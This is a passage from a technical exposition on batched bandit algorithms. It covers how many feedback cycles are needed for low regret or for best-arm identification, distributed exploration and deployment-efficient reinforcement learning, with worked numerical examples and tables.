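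The ratio α is less informative about well-designed schedules, because it penalizes a long first batch as much as a long last one. For the three-batch minimax grid over a million trials, α is about 2,700. With two arms, √(αKT) is over 70,000, while explore-then-commit on that grid has regret on the order of 2,700.

### The floor at realistic sizes

Solving the chain of inequalities with its constants gives a floor of

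$$R\ge\left(\frac{T}{8\sqrt e}\right)^{2/3}\approx 1{,}790$$

for two batches and a million trials. For three batches the same calculation gives about 440. The usual yardstick, √T, is 1,000. A sharper one is the figure of 637 that Kolnogorov computed for the best fully sequential policy. Two batches are therefore clearly not enough to match continuous feedback. The floor for three batches is lower than what even a fully sequential learner must lose, so it excludes nothing.

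This is partly because the proof uses a general-purpose inequality, which is not tight for normal distributions. The best rule for telling the two worlds apart picks the one in which the data are more probable. Its probability of error is exactly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ√t/2. At Δ = 1/√t this is 31%, where the inequality guarantees only 15%. With the exact error and the worst gap for it, which is about 1.5/√t, the two conditions on the schedule become

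$$R\ge\frac{t_1}{2},\qquad R\ge\frac{0.34\,t_{k+1}}{\sqrt{t_k}}.$$

The floors then roughly double:

| Batches (M) | Floor from the general inequality, 10⁶ trials | Floor from the exact error, 10⁶ trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,790 | 3,870 |
| 3 | 440 | 960 |
| 4 | 250 | 550 |
| 5 | 190 | 430 |

These figures are for two arms, a static grid, gaps of up to 1 and results with a standard deviation of 1. For two batches, the floor is 3,870, about six times the fully sequential figure of 637. The simple plan achieves 3,900, which leaves little room for improvement. Three batches must lose at least 960, about 50% more than a fully sequential learner but still slightly less than √T. From four batches on, the floor falls below the 637 that already applies with continuous feedback, so it adds no further restriction. This argument therefore can't rule out reaching 637 with four batches, but it doesn't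 prove that it's possible.

The minimum number of batches grows slowly with the horizon. By the exact-error calculation, three batches must incur more regret than the best fully sequential policy once the horizon passes about 3,000 trials. The threshold is about 70 million trials for four batches and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for five, each more than the square of the one before. If a learner accepts twice the fully sequential regret, the argument does not rule out three batches until the horizon reaches about 50 million trials.

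## How many more cycles does it take to profit from easy cases?

Four or five batches on the minimax grid keep worst-case regret low, but they waste trials on the worse arm when the other is clearly better. Suppose one treatment cures 90% of patients and another cures 40%, and a million patients need treatment. Ignoring constants, about 50 patients are enough to show which treatment is better. With five batches, the first batch on the minimax grid has 1,250 patients. About 600 of the extra 1,200 get the worse treatment, so about 300 fewer are cured than if everyone in that group had received the better one.

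Adding batches to this grid hardly helps, because its first batch never has fewer than √T trials, or 1,000 here. There is no worst-case reason to shorten it, since the policy could lose about 1,000 anyway if the gap were small. The waste also grows with the horizon. With a trillion trials, the first batch has at least a million, but the number needed to detect a gap of 0.5 rises only from about 50 to about 105.

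To do well on easy problems too, a learner needs its first results much sooner. The target is now the instance-dependent rate, log(TΔ²)/Δ, for every gap Δ simultaneously.

### Batches that grow by a constant ratio

On the geometric grid, each batch ends at a fixed multiple b of the previous end: at trials b, b², b³ and so on. The last of the M batches has to end at T, so

$$b=T^{1/M}.$$

Let τ be the number of trials it takes to detect the gap, which is about log(TΔ²)/Δ². The learner doesn't know τ, but the first batch to end after trial τ ends no later than trial bτ. The learner therefore decides at most b times too late, and its regret is at most about

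$$\Delta\times b\tau \;=\; T^{1/M}\,\frac{\log(T\Delta^2)}{\Delta}.$$

If the gap is too small to detect before the last batch, the policy picks the leader without a test. Perchet and colleagues bound the probability that the leader is the wrong arm, and with their bound the expected loss in the last batch is at most about 6b/Δ. This is no worse than the loss from deciding late. (Their version of the grid uses T/log T in place of T, which makes the ratio slightly smaller.)

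With six batches and a million trials, b is 10. A gap of 0.5 takes 50 trials to detect, so the policy acts on it at trial 100. A gap of 0.33 takes about 107 trials, slightly too many for the policy to act at trial 100, so it acts at trial 1,000.

| Batches (M) | Ratio b = largest factor above the instance-dependent rate | Worst-case factor above √T, geometric grid | Worst-case factor above √T, minimax grid |
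|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

These figures are for a million trials and ignore constant and logarithmic factors. Fourteen is roughly the natural logarithm of a million. With log T batches the ratio is always e, or about 2.7, and with log₂ T batches it is 2.

In the worst case, the geometric grid's loss exceeds √T by a factor of √b. The hardest gap between arms is about √(b/T), which is just too small to detect before the last batch begins at trial T/b. A learner that picks the wrong arm for that batch loses about T × √(b/T) = √(bT). With two or three batches, doing better on easy problems therefore makes the worst-case loss much larger, but with 20 batches the increase is only about 40%.

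The two-batch geometric grid has a first batch of √T trials, the size recommended in most of the Bayesian studies after Colton's. Its worst-case regret is of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for the best two-batch plan. The ratio b also helps explain why the geometric grid did worse than the minimax grid in the five-batch simulations, because b is still about 7 with 20,000 trials and five batches.

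### Equal batches

Clinical trials commonly use equal batches, which Perchet and colleagues call the arithmetic grid. With M equal batches, the first ends at trial T/M, so the learner loses on the order of ΔT/M before it sees any data. When the gap Δ is large, a fully sequential learner loses only about log T, so nearly all of the first-batch loss is excess regret, of order T/M.

Dividing a million trials into 20 equal batches puts the first analysis at trial 50,000. If the gap is 0.5, that is a thousand times too late, whereas 20 batches on the geometric grid allow a decision at about trial 63. A learner with equal batches would need 10,000 of them to decide by trial 100. (Perchet and colleagues also state T/M as a lower bound on the excess regret of every policy with M batches. That can't be right, because it contradicts their own theorem for the minimax grid, whose total regret is far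 lower.)

Equal spacing matters less when a trial of 1,000 patients precedes treatment of a million. The main risk then is the long final batch, as in the earlier example where every analysis comes too early.

### How many batches are necessary?

The two-world argument from the previous section also gives a lower bound here. It showed that at a gap of 1/√t_k, any learner has a regret of at least t_{k+1}/(4√e √t_k). Multiplying both sides by the gap gives

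$$\Delta R\;\ge\;\frac{1}{4\sqrt e}\cdot\frac{t_{k+1}}{t_k}.$$

For the first batch, a gap of 1 gives ΔR ≥ t₁/4. The M numbers t₁, t₂/t₁, t₃/t₂, …, T/t_{M−1} multiply to T, so at least one of them is T^(1/M) or more. Every schedule therefore has some gap at which the regret is at least about 0.15 × T^(1/M)/Δ. The geometric grid makes all M numbers equal, so no other static schedule has a smaller maximum.

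To keep regret within a constant multiple of log T/Δ at every gap, T^(1/M) can be at most of order log T. This means that M must be at least of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\log\log T}.$$

Gao and colleagues prove this for any number of arms. Their lower bound on regret for adaptive grids is again weaker by a factor of M², but here that changes only the constant factor in the number of batches needed. They also prove that order log T batches are enough.

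For a million trials, and ignoring constants, log T/log log T is about 5 and log T is about 14. The theorems do not settle what happens for numbers of batches between these two. The lower bound relies on gaps at which the learner still has a substantial chance of error. The policies, however, keep splitting their trials until they are almost certain, which takes about log T times as many results. A policy that favoured the leader before it was certain might need fewer batches than the geometric grid.

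### Many arms

Apart from logarithms, the bound that Gao and colleagues prove for K arms is T^(1/M) × K/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. Esfandiari and colleagues replace this with

$$9\,T^{1/M}\,\ln(2KTM)\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

which holds for any number of batches and also removes a factor of log K. Their example has one arm with an average of 1, a second with 1 − 1/K and the rest with 0. With 100 arms, K/Δ_min is 10,000, while the sum of the 1/Δᵢ is only 198.

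In batch j, each surviving arm gets about bʲ trials. An arm with gap Δᵢ that survives a batch has had at most order log T/Δᵢ² trials, because otherwise the test would have removed it. The next batch multiplies that total by about b, so the policy drops the arm after at most order b log T/Δᵢ² trials, whatever happens to the other arms.

The new bound also has much smaller constants. Take two arms with outcomes of cured or not cured, a gap of 0.5, a million trials and six batches. The bound of Perchet and colleagues guarantees a regret below about 156,000, compared with 500,000 for always using the worse arm. The bound of Esfandiari and colleagues guarantees about 3,060, or 650 with 20 batches. Both of these figures are still far above the fully sequential rate of about 25, which ignores constants.

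When an outside party fixes the batch lengths, deciding late can lead to more regret. Qiao and Wu measure such schedules by a ratio α, which is of the same order as b on a geometric grid. They prove an upper bound on regret of order α² log(KT) × Σ 1/Δᵢ for any schedule, and construct a case in which every learner's regret is at least of order α^(3/2) × Σ 1/Δᵢ.

In their hard case, two of the K arms are good and nearly tied, and the batches have K, K² and K³ trials. With 100 arms, that is 100, 10,000 and a million trials. The first batch averages one trial per arm, too few to find the good pair. The second then gives each of the pair about 100 trials, too few to detect a gap of 0.1 between them. The learner must allocate the last million trials on that evidence, and its expected loss is of order 100,000. The last batch is only about 100 times as long as the first two combined, but it has about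 10,000 times as many trials as either good arm has had so far. The exact power of α is still unknown, but it lies between 3/2 and 2.

### One fixed problem, very long horizons

The count of log T/log log T applies to a learner that must do well at every gap for a given horizon. If the arms stay fixed while the horizon grows without limit, a learner needs far fewer batches. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) proves that three batches are enough for the best possible regret in this limit, and that no policy can achieve it with fewer than three on average. The result is for linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features and the learner has to find the weights. In the paper's algorithm, the first batch gives rough estimates of the gaps, the second tries each arm as many times as those estimates require, and the third uses the best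 arm.

This plan needs a first batch that is long enough to estimate the gap but much shorter than log T. Estimating a gap of 0.1 takes at least about 100 trials, so log T would have to be well above 100, which means more than 10⁴³ trials. The three-batch result therefore hardly applies to experiments of realistic size.

*Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a constant number of batches is also enough for two ordinary arms in this limit. Its policy achieves the best possible regret of 2 log T/Δ, while ordinary explore-then-commit policies that are not given the gap have at least twice that regret. The policy plays the leading arm for a long stretch, which measures that arm's average almost exactly, and then tests the other arm again. With one average known, the test needs half as many trials of the other arm.

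Not knowing the horizon again raises the number of batches needed. In *Almost Optimal Anytime Algorithm for Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2021) prove that no fixed multiple of log log T batches then achieves the best possible regret in the limit, but a number that grows slightly faster than log log T does. The batched Thompson sampling of Kalkanlı and Özgür also works without a known horizon, and for two arms its regret is of order log T/Δ whatever the gap Δ. It ends a batch once the number of times it has switched between arms has grown by a set factor. As evidence builds up, it rarely tries the worse arm, so each batch lasts much longer than the one before, and for fixed arms it uses order log log T batches on average.

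### The two counts side by side

This table gives the number of batches each goal takes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first row uses the minimax grid and the others use the geometric grid.

| Goal | 10⁶ trials | 10¹² trials | 10²⁴ trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret within a factor of 2 of √T | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the instance-dependent rate at every gap | 6 | 12 | 24 |
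| Within a factor of 2.7 at every gap | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| Within a factor of 2 at every gap | 20 | 40 | 80 |

With a million trials, three cycles before the last batch are enough to keep worst-case regret close to the best possible, but keeping regret close to the best possible on every problem takes 13 to 19. Squaring the number of trials raises the three cycles to four and doubles the 13 to 19.

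Adapting to unknown difficulty sometimes takes fewer batches. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* studies a model where the best arm depends on the characteristics of each case. In that model, on the order of log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to perform within logarithmic factors of a learner that knows how hard the problem is. This standard is looser because it compares worst cases among problems of similar difficulty instead of judging the learner on each problem separately.

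A learner on the geometric grid also rarely uses all its cycles. Once it has committed to an arm, it needs no more analyses, and the remaining trials form a single batch. It therefore uses about log τ/log b cycles, which depends on how many trials the problem requires and not directly on the horizon. With 20 batches planned for a million trials, and again ignoring constants, the learner commits after 6 cycles if the gap is 0.5, after 10 if it is 0.1, and after 16 if it is 0.01. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) finds a similar logarithmic count for learners that only have to identify the best arm.

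## Does the floor remain when bad trials cost nothing?

A company comparing skin cream formulas cares about which one it ends up selling, and loses little when a volunteer tries a weaker one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast this with a trial for a severe disease, where the patients in the trial are also the patients the doctors are trying to cure. Their interest came from computer Go, where simulating a bad move takes as much processor time as simulating a good one. They judge an algorithm in this setting by its simple regret, the gap in average reward between the best arm and the arm it finally recommends.

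The floor of about log log T batches does not apply to simple regret, which measures only how good the final choice is. The floor exists because every trial of a worse arm adds to the total loss, including trials run in parallel. Under simple regret, if trials are unlimited, one batch is enough to find the best arm on any list short enough to test in full.

### Why one batch is enough

In the two-world argument, a learner that picks the wrong arm for a long batch loses the gap Δ on every trial until the batch ends. When only the final answer counts, the learner can lose the gap only once, after seeing all t results. Its probability of error, averaged over the two worlds, is at least the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ√t/2. This bound depends on the number of trials but not on how the learner divides them into batches.

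With two arms and normal results, a single evenly split batch achieves exactly this probability. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2/√t, so with a million trials and a gap of 0.005, the worse arm comes out ahead 0.6% of the time. For a fixed number of trials, continuous feedback can't improve on this. Expected simple regret is highest at a gap of about 1.5/√t, where it is 0.34/√t, or 0.00034 for a million trials.

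The same batch is terrible by the standard of the earlier sections: with a gap of 0.5, its regret is 250,000.

Keeping regret low can make the final recommendation worse. A policy with nearly the lowest possible regret uses each inferior arm only about log t times in t trials. If unlucky early results make the best arm look inferior, the policy nearly stops using it, so few later results can correct the mistake. Bubeck and colleagues prove that with three or more arms and success-or-failure outcomes, the simple regret of such a policy can fall no faster than a power of 1/t for some orderings of the arms. With an even split, it falls exponentially. This difference matters most in long experiments. With a small or moderate number of trials, they find that a low-regret policy can give better recommendations than an even split, probably because it uses fewer trials on clearly inferior arms.

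### What extra rounds save

With many arms, feedback reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose one of n arms is better than all the others by Δ. In a single batch, the learner must measure every arm precisely enough that none of the n − 1 worse ones appears to be the best by chance. This takes on the order of n log n/Δ² trials, while a fully sequential learner needs only about n/Δ².

Singling out one arm among n takes log₂ n bits of information. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, show that a trial in the first round provides at most on the order of Δ²/n bits, because it has only one chance in n of involving the special arm. The first bit therefore takes about n/Δ² trials. Once the learner has halved the list, the next bit takes half as many trials, and the one after that a quarter, so all the bits together take about 2n/Δ². A learner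 with one batch needs about n/Δ² trials for every bit, so its total is about (n log₂ n)/Δ², which is where the log n comes from.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how much each extra round saves. Their rounds are batches in the sense used so far. With r rounds, and a probability of error of at most δ, their algorithm finds the best arm using on the order of

$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\left(\log^{(r)} n+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

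trials. Here log^(r) n means the logarithm taken r times, and it counts as 1 if it falls below that. The learner must know a lower bound on Δ in advance.

For 65,536 arms, taking base-2 logarithms repeatedly gives 16, 4, 2 and 1. By this formula, four rounds achieve the best possible order of magnitude for the number of trials, and a single round needs at most about 16 times as many. The true ratio is smaller because the number of trials also includes a log(1/δ) term, however many rounds there are. The last column of this table is based on the trial numbers in the published algorithm, with a gap of 0.1, a 5% chance of error and success-or-failure outcomes.

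| Rounds | Multiplier log^(r) n | Trials in the published algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 306 million |
| 2 | 4 | 165 million |
| 3 | 2 | 167 million |
| 4 | 1 | 201 million |

With these constants, the algorithm needs the fewest trials with two rounds, and less than twice as many with one. A third or fourth round raises the total, because the algorithm tests the surviving arms again in each round and divides its allowance for error among more rounds. A version with better-tuned constants might benefit more from the extra rounds. Even with 65,536 arms, one very large batch needs only a moderate multiple of the trials that several well-planned batches would.

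### Aggressive elimination

Earlier algorithms that achieved the best worst-case number of trials needed on the order of log n rounds for n arms. A typical one halves the number of arms each round, which takes 16 rounds for 65,536 arms. Agarwal and colleagues call their faster method aggressive elimination. In each round, the learner tries all the remaining arms equally often, ranks them by their averages and keeps only the top ones. With four rounds, the method cuts 65,536 arms to 32,769, then to about 8,400, then to 645, and picks the winner from those.

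The cuts get deeper because a shorter list leaves more trials for each arm. If the list has shrunk by a factor of x, the same budget gives each remaining arm x times as many trials. The chance of badly overestimating an inferior arm falls exponentially with its number of trials, so the next cut can shrink the list by a factor exponential in x. Early rounds can overestimate many bad arms without harm, as long as those arms don't push the best one off the list.

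This takes log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. For n = 65,536 it is 4, and for any n up to 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, it is at most 5. This is why Agarwal and colleagues remark that five rounds are enough for any realistic input.

They also prove that a learner limited to the order of n/Δ² trials needs essentially log* n rounds. Their hard case has one good arm at a random position among n − 1 equally bad ones. With so few trials, the first round leaves the good arm hidden in a large pool of about equally likely candidates. The learner then faces almost the same problem with one fewer round. Repeating this argument leaves a learner with one round and a large pool, and the count of bits shows that its budget is too small.

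The lower bound has a factor of r⁴ in its denominator, so for 65,536 arms and two rounds, the multiplier of 4 is divided by 16 and the bound falls below n/Δ². The theorem shows that the required number of rounds grows without limit as n does, but it doesn't establish that 65,536 arms require four rounds. A learner that must also limit its trials therefore still faces a minimum number of rounds, but that minimum is so low and grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice.

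### When most arms are far behind

When every inferior arm is about Δ behind the best, n/Δ² trials is the best possible. On many real lists, one or two arms are close rivals and the rest are far worse. A learner with feedback drops the bad arms quickly, so it needs only roughly the sum of 1/Δᵢ² trials over the inferior arms, where Δᵢ is how far arm i is behind the best.

Suppose that among 65,536 arms, one rival is 0.01 behind the best and all the others are 0.5 behind. The sum of the inverse squared gaps is about 272,000 trials. With a single batch, there is no earlier data to identify the rival, so every arm has to be tested enough to detect a gap of 0.01. This takes about 655 million trials, or 2,400 times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding a second batch would avoid most of these extra trials, because a short first batch would eliminate all but the top two arms, and only those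 two would need the longer test.

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, construct lists of arms on which a second batch helps less. The arms form a pyramid, with many far below the best and fewer at each level closer to it. The learner has enough trials to measure arms finely only after it has eliminated the lower levels, and each batch eliminates only a few levels. If the learner fixes all its choices at the start of each round, it needs on the order of ln n/ln ln n rounds to come within logarithmic factors of the number of trials a fully sequential learner needs. For 65,536 arms that is about five rounds, ignoring constants.

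In practice, the saving from continuous feedback can be modest. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification*, tested an algorithm that uses a first batch to estimate the gaps and then gives each arm about as many trials as those estimates require. In one set of simulations with a permitted error of 1 in 10 billion, it used three batches and about 6,360 trials. Track-and-Stop, a fully sequential algorithm that revises its plan after every trial, used about 1,750. The three-batch algorithm therefore needed 3.6 times as many trials, or 2.9 times as many when the permitted error was 1 in 100,000. An older elimination algorithm needed only two batches but used 214,830 trials at the strictest setting, so the choice of batched algorithm affected the number of trials far more than the move from 1,750 batches to three.

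The proof that three batches are enough applies only in the limit as the permitted error approaches zero. At a fixed level of error, the number of batches a learner needs to keep its total number of trials low depends on how much is known beforehand about the difficulty of the problem. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* gives an algorithm that needs at most five batches if the exact difficulty is known.

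### Many agents who rarely share results

So far, one learner has received all the results at the end of each batch. In large organisations, each team or machine often runs its own trials one after another and learns from each result immediately, but seldom receives the others' results. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, were motivated by websites that spread their traffic over many machines in several data centres. They asked how much faster k such agents can find the best arm than one agent alone. Ideally, they would be k times faster.

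If k agents share results only once, at the end, they are about √k times as fast as one agent, so 10,000 agents are about 100 times as fast. If they never share results, they are no faster than one agent.

A simple majority vote would not achieve even this speedup, because each agent would first have to solve the whole problem with a reasonable chance of success. Dividing the arms among the agents can also fail, since an agent whose share includes two nearly equal arms may have a problem as hard as the original. In a compromise by Hillel and colleagues, each agent takes a random sample of 6n/√k arms, spends half its trials looking for the best arm in the sample, and spends the other half measuring its choice more precisely. With 10,000 agents, each sample contains 6% of the arms, and at least 200 agents can be expected to choose the best arm overall. The group considers only arms that more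 than 100 agents chose, pools the measurements of those arms, and picks the one with the highest average.

Hillel and colleagues prove that no method can in general give k agents a speedup much greater than √k. In their hard case, two good arms are mixed in with a large number of worthless ones. Suppose there are a million arms and the two good ones differ by about 0.002. Ignoring constants, a single agent needs about a million trials to find the pair and another million to tell which is better. For 10,000 agents to be 10,000 times as fast, each would have only about 100 trials, which is too few. Each agent would have one chance in 10,000 of coming across the best arm, so only about one would find it, and that agent could give it at most 100 trials. With 10,000 trials each, a speedup of √10,000 = 100, about 100 agents find the best arm and can give it 10,000 trials apiece, which adds up to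 the required million.

One more exchange halfway through would solve this case. The agents who had found the pair would tell the others, and all 10,000 could then study it. The pyramid lists are harder because each exchange lets the agents eliminate only a few more levels.

Tao and colleagues work out the general relation between sharing and speed. They count rounds as the number of exchanges plus one. With K agents, R rounds and a fixed amount of time, their algorithm achieves a speedup of about

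$$K^{\frac{R-1}{R}}.$$

With two rounds, a million agents are then about 1,000 times as fast as one agent. The speedup rises to about 10,000 times with three rounds and 100,000 times with six. With 14 rounds, which is about ln K, the formula gives 373,000.

The algorithm first reduces the number of arms to at most K by assigning them to agents at random and having each agent look for the best arm in its share. In each remaining round, the agents divide evenly among the surviving arms and compare results at the end. With a million arms, a million agents and three rounds, the number of arms falls from a million to 10,000, then to 100, then to one. The number of agents on each arm rises from one to 100 to 10,000, so the comparison becomes more precise as the remaining arms become harder to separate.

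Tao and colleagues also prove that K agents need on the order of ln K/ln ln K rounds to achieve a speedup within logarithmic factors of K. For a million agents, that is about five rounds, ignoring constants. Instance-dependent regret follows the same pattern, with the number of trials in place of the number of agents.

The examples with a million agents only illustrate how the exponent changes. Their speedups aren't guaranteed, because the theorem divides the speedup by the fourth power of ln(nTK), where T is the time available to each agent. With 1,000 arms and a million time steps, this factor is about 1.4 million, which is more than the number of agents.

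### A round of sharing is not a batch

In this model, an agent may run thousands of trials within one round and revise its plan after each. Under the batched-bandit definition, such a round contains thousands of batches. The limits on speedup therefore come from the time or resources that communication takes, not from slow experiments. If each trial takes six months, an agent that runs 1,000 of them in sequence needs 500 years, even if it shares every result immediately.

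If agents share everything after each trial, they act as one learner whose batches contain one trial per agent, so the batch theorems apply directly.

The √k limit also assumes that the group has to match a single agent who takes full advantage of the actual gaps between the arms. Hillel and colleagues point out that if only the worst case matters, spreading the trials evenly over all the arms comes within logarithmic factors of the fewest possible trials. The agents can do this independently, pool their results once at the end, and still be nearly k times as fast as one agent.

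### Which experiments the floor applies to

A learner that aims for low regret needs several cycles "however many trials each cycle runs", but one cycle is enough to identify the best option on a modest list if the cycle can hold enough trials. Suppose a laboratory has 100 designs, each of which passes or fails a test, and wants to find the best with 95% confidence when it leads by at least 10 percentage points. A standard bound shows that about 1,660 tests of each design are enough, so a laboratory that can run 166,000 tests at once needs only one cycle. Doctors comparing 100 treatments on patients could run the same batch, but 99% of the patients would receive something other than the best treatment.

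Harmless tests can help even when the final users' results count. Suppose a firm has two designs and a million customers, and results have a standard deviation of 1. If the firm first runs a million harmless tests in one batch, then gives every customer the design that did better, its worst-case expected loss over all customers is about 340. That loss is at least 637 if the firm has to learn from the customers themselves, even if it can revise its choice after each customer.

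## Which problems need many cycles however many trials each one runs?

A laboratory can find the best of 100 designs in one cycle because it can list all the designs beforehand and test them side by side. In other problems, the learner can't list the useful tests beforehand because they depend on earlier results, and there are too many possibilities to test all at once. These problems need many cycles, even if each cycle can run a million trials.

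### A lock that gives way one digit at a time

Imagine a lock with a 30-digit code. After each try, it clicks once for each correct digit before the first mistake, counting from the left. A try therefore gives no information about the seventh digit unless the first six are right.

A learner who makes one try at a time needs at most ten tries per digit, or 300 in all. Another learner might make a million tries in parallel but hear the clicks only after the whole batch is over. A million tries cover every combination of six digits, so each batch gives the next six digits and the whole code takes five batches. With a trillion tries per batch, each batch gives up to twelve digits and the code takes three batches. Finishing in one batch would take 10³⁰ tries.

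A lock with H digits, each with d possible values, takes about

$$\frac{H}{\log_d N}$$

batches of N tries. Squaring the number of tries halves the number of batches. More parallel tries do help, but each extra digit per batch multiplies the cost of the batch by d.

Small changes to the lock would remove the need for many cycles. If the only feedback were whether the whole code was right, the learner would need up to 10³⁰ tries however they were scheduled, and seeing some results earlier wouldn't help. If the feedback showed which digits were right, a single batch of ten tries would be enough (all zeros, all ones, and so on). Many cycles are unavoidable only when partial success shows where to look next and the learner can't find that out any other way.

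In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can try any arm at any time. Results from earlier cycles only help it divide its trials among arms it already knows about, which is why it needs so few cycles (about log log T for low regret over T trials, and at most log* n to find the best of n arms with as few trials as possible).

### Where the count stays near log log T

A problem can have infinitely many options without needing many cycles. *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* (Feng, Huang and Wang, 2021) studies arms that fill a continuous space, where the average result changes no faster than a known rate from one setting to another. Its algorithm works like BaSE, but it uses cubes of the space in place of single arms and cuts the surviving cubes into smaller ones after each batch. The first batch covers the whole space coarsely.

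Halving the edges of the cubes after every batch takes on the order of log T batches. Feng and colleagues reduce this to order log log T by shrinking the cubes a lot at first and less each time after that. They also prove that no algorithm can match the fully sequential rate with fewer batches. In their simulation with two settings and 80,000 trials, the algorithm took four batches.

The best arm may also depend on the case, as when one drug suits younger patients and another older ones. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, sort similar cases into bins and compare two arms within each bin. As data accumulate, they split the bins, matching their width to the size of each batch. With bins of fixed width, the regret is higher by a power of T. About log log T batches are again enough, provided the learner knows roughly how often the two arms are nearly tied.

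*Robust Batched Bandits* (Guo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) allows heavy-tailed results, where rare extreme values can dominate an ordinary average. Its algorithm can split an arm's results into groups, average each group and take the median of those averages. A few extreme values have little effect on that median.

The same calculation governs all three problems. Suppose that after t trials, the learner could still be losing about t^(−γ) per trial without being able to tell. With two ordinary arms, γ is 1/2. If the next batch ends at trial a × t^γ, it costs at most about a. Repeating the steps that led to the minimax grid gives a worst-case regret with M batches of about

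$$T^{\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^M}},$$

compared with T^(1−γ) for a fully sequential learner. The number of batches needed to come close to the sequential rate is about log log T divided by log(1/γ).

For d continuous settings, γ is 1/(d + 2). For heavy-tailed rewards, it is ε/(1 + ε). Here 1 + ε is the highest power of the deviations from the mean that is sure to have a finite average, so ε = 1 means a finite variance. In the model of Jiang and Ma, γ depends on the number of characteristics, the smoothness of the rewards and how rarely the arms are nearly tied. The table shows examples for a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms.

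| Problem | γ | Fully sequential regret | Excess factor, 3 batches | Excess factor, 5 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary arms | 1/2 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| One continuous setting | 1/3 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| Two continuous settings | 1/4 | 32,000 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| Two arms, heavy tails with ε = 1/2 | 1/3 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| Best arm depends on one characteristic, near-ties rare | 2/3 | 100 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

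Heavier tails and more settings reduce the number of batches needed because, as with rough functions, the fully sequential learner does worse too. Guo and colleagues found this surprising, since noisier data might seem to call for more frequent analysis. The last row shows the opposite case, where a fully sequential learner loses only about 100 over a million trials, so the loss from a batch of the wrong length is large by comparison. For instance-dependent regret, Guo and colleagues find that the number of batches needed stays at order log T however heavy the tails are.

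### Decisions that come in sequence

A course of treatment may have several stages, and what a doctor can learn about the third depends on how patients fared in the first two. Reinforcement learning deals with problems like this. Each episode has H steps. At each step, the learner observes the current state and chooses an action, which affects both its reward and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions.

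Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, count how many times a learner must change its policy to find a nearly optimal one. In each deployment, the learner fixes a policy, runs it for N episodes and then studies the results, so a deployment is a batch in which each trial is a whole episode. The fixed policy may choose at random among many other policies. Rewards and the chances of reaching each next state depend linearly on d known features of the state and action.

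They prove that, in the worst case, any learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\log_d(NH)}$$

deployments. This is almost exactly the formula for the lock. A learner that knows too little about one step can't find a policy that reaches far beyond it, so each deployment extends its knowledge by only about log_d(NH) steps. With ten features, 100 steps and a million episodes per deployment, it advances about eight steps at a time and needs about 12 deployments, ignoring constants. A trillion episodes per deployment reduces this to about seven.

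If the learner can't mix policies at random, the minimum rises to the order of dH, or 1,000 in this example. The hard problem has about dH separate directions to explore, and a policy without randomness reaches only a few of them. If N could grow exponentially, a single deployment could try a close match for every possible policy. Huang, Chen and colleagues exclude this by requiring N to grow no faster than a polynomial in d, H and the desired precision.

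The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) comes close to the minimum number of deployments. It finds a policy within ε of the best in H deployments and about d²H⁵/ε² episodes in total. Each deployment explores one step, using what was learned about the earlier steps to reach it. The algorithm works only if some policy can explore every direction at every step.

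Low regret requires more. Qiao and Wang prove that a learner whose regret is near the best possible over T steps needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\log_d T}+\log\log T$$

batches. The first term reflects the time it takes to discover what lies further along, and the second is the ordinary floor for bandits. When an episode has only one step, the first term is negligible.

With equal batches, a regret of order √T takes on the order of √T deployments here, as it does for bandits. In *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, Xiong, Wang and Yang (2023) obtain a regret of about √(dK) + dK/B for a broad class of problems, where K is the number of episodes, B is the number of equal batches and d measures the problem's difficulty. With d = 10 and a million episodes, the second term is larger than the first until B reaches about 3,200.

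### Starting from the middle

The learner needs so many deployments because it can reach later steps only through earlier ones. In the video game Breakout, for example, a player knocks bricks out of a wall, and a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Huang, Chen and colleagues note that the minimum number of deployments could be lower if episodes began in a wide enough variety of states, or if the learner could reach every state within a few steps.

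One batch is enough when the number of states is limited and a simulator can start from any of them. The learner tries every action in every state equally often, estimates the effects, and computes the best policy. Likewise, a chemist who can buy the product of step 16 can study step 17 without first perfecting the 16 steps before it.

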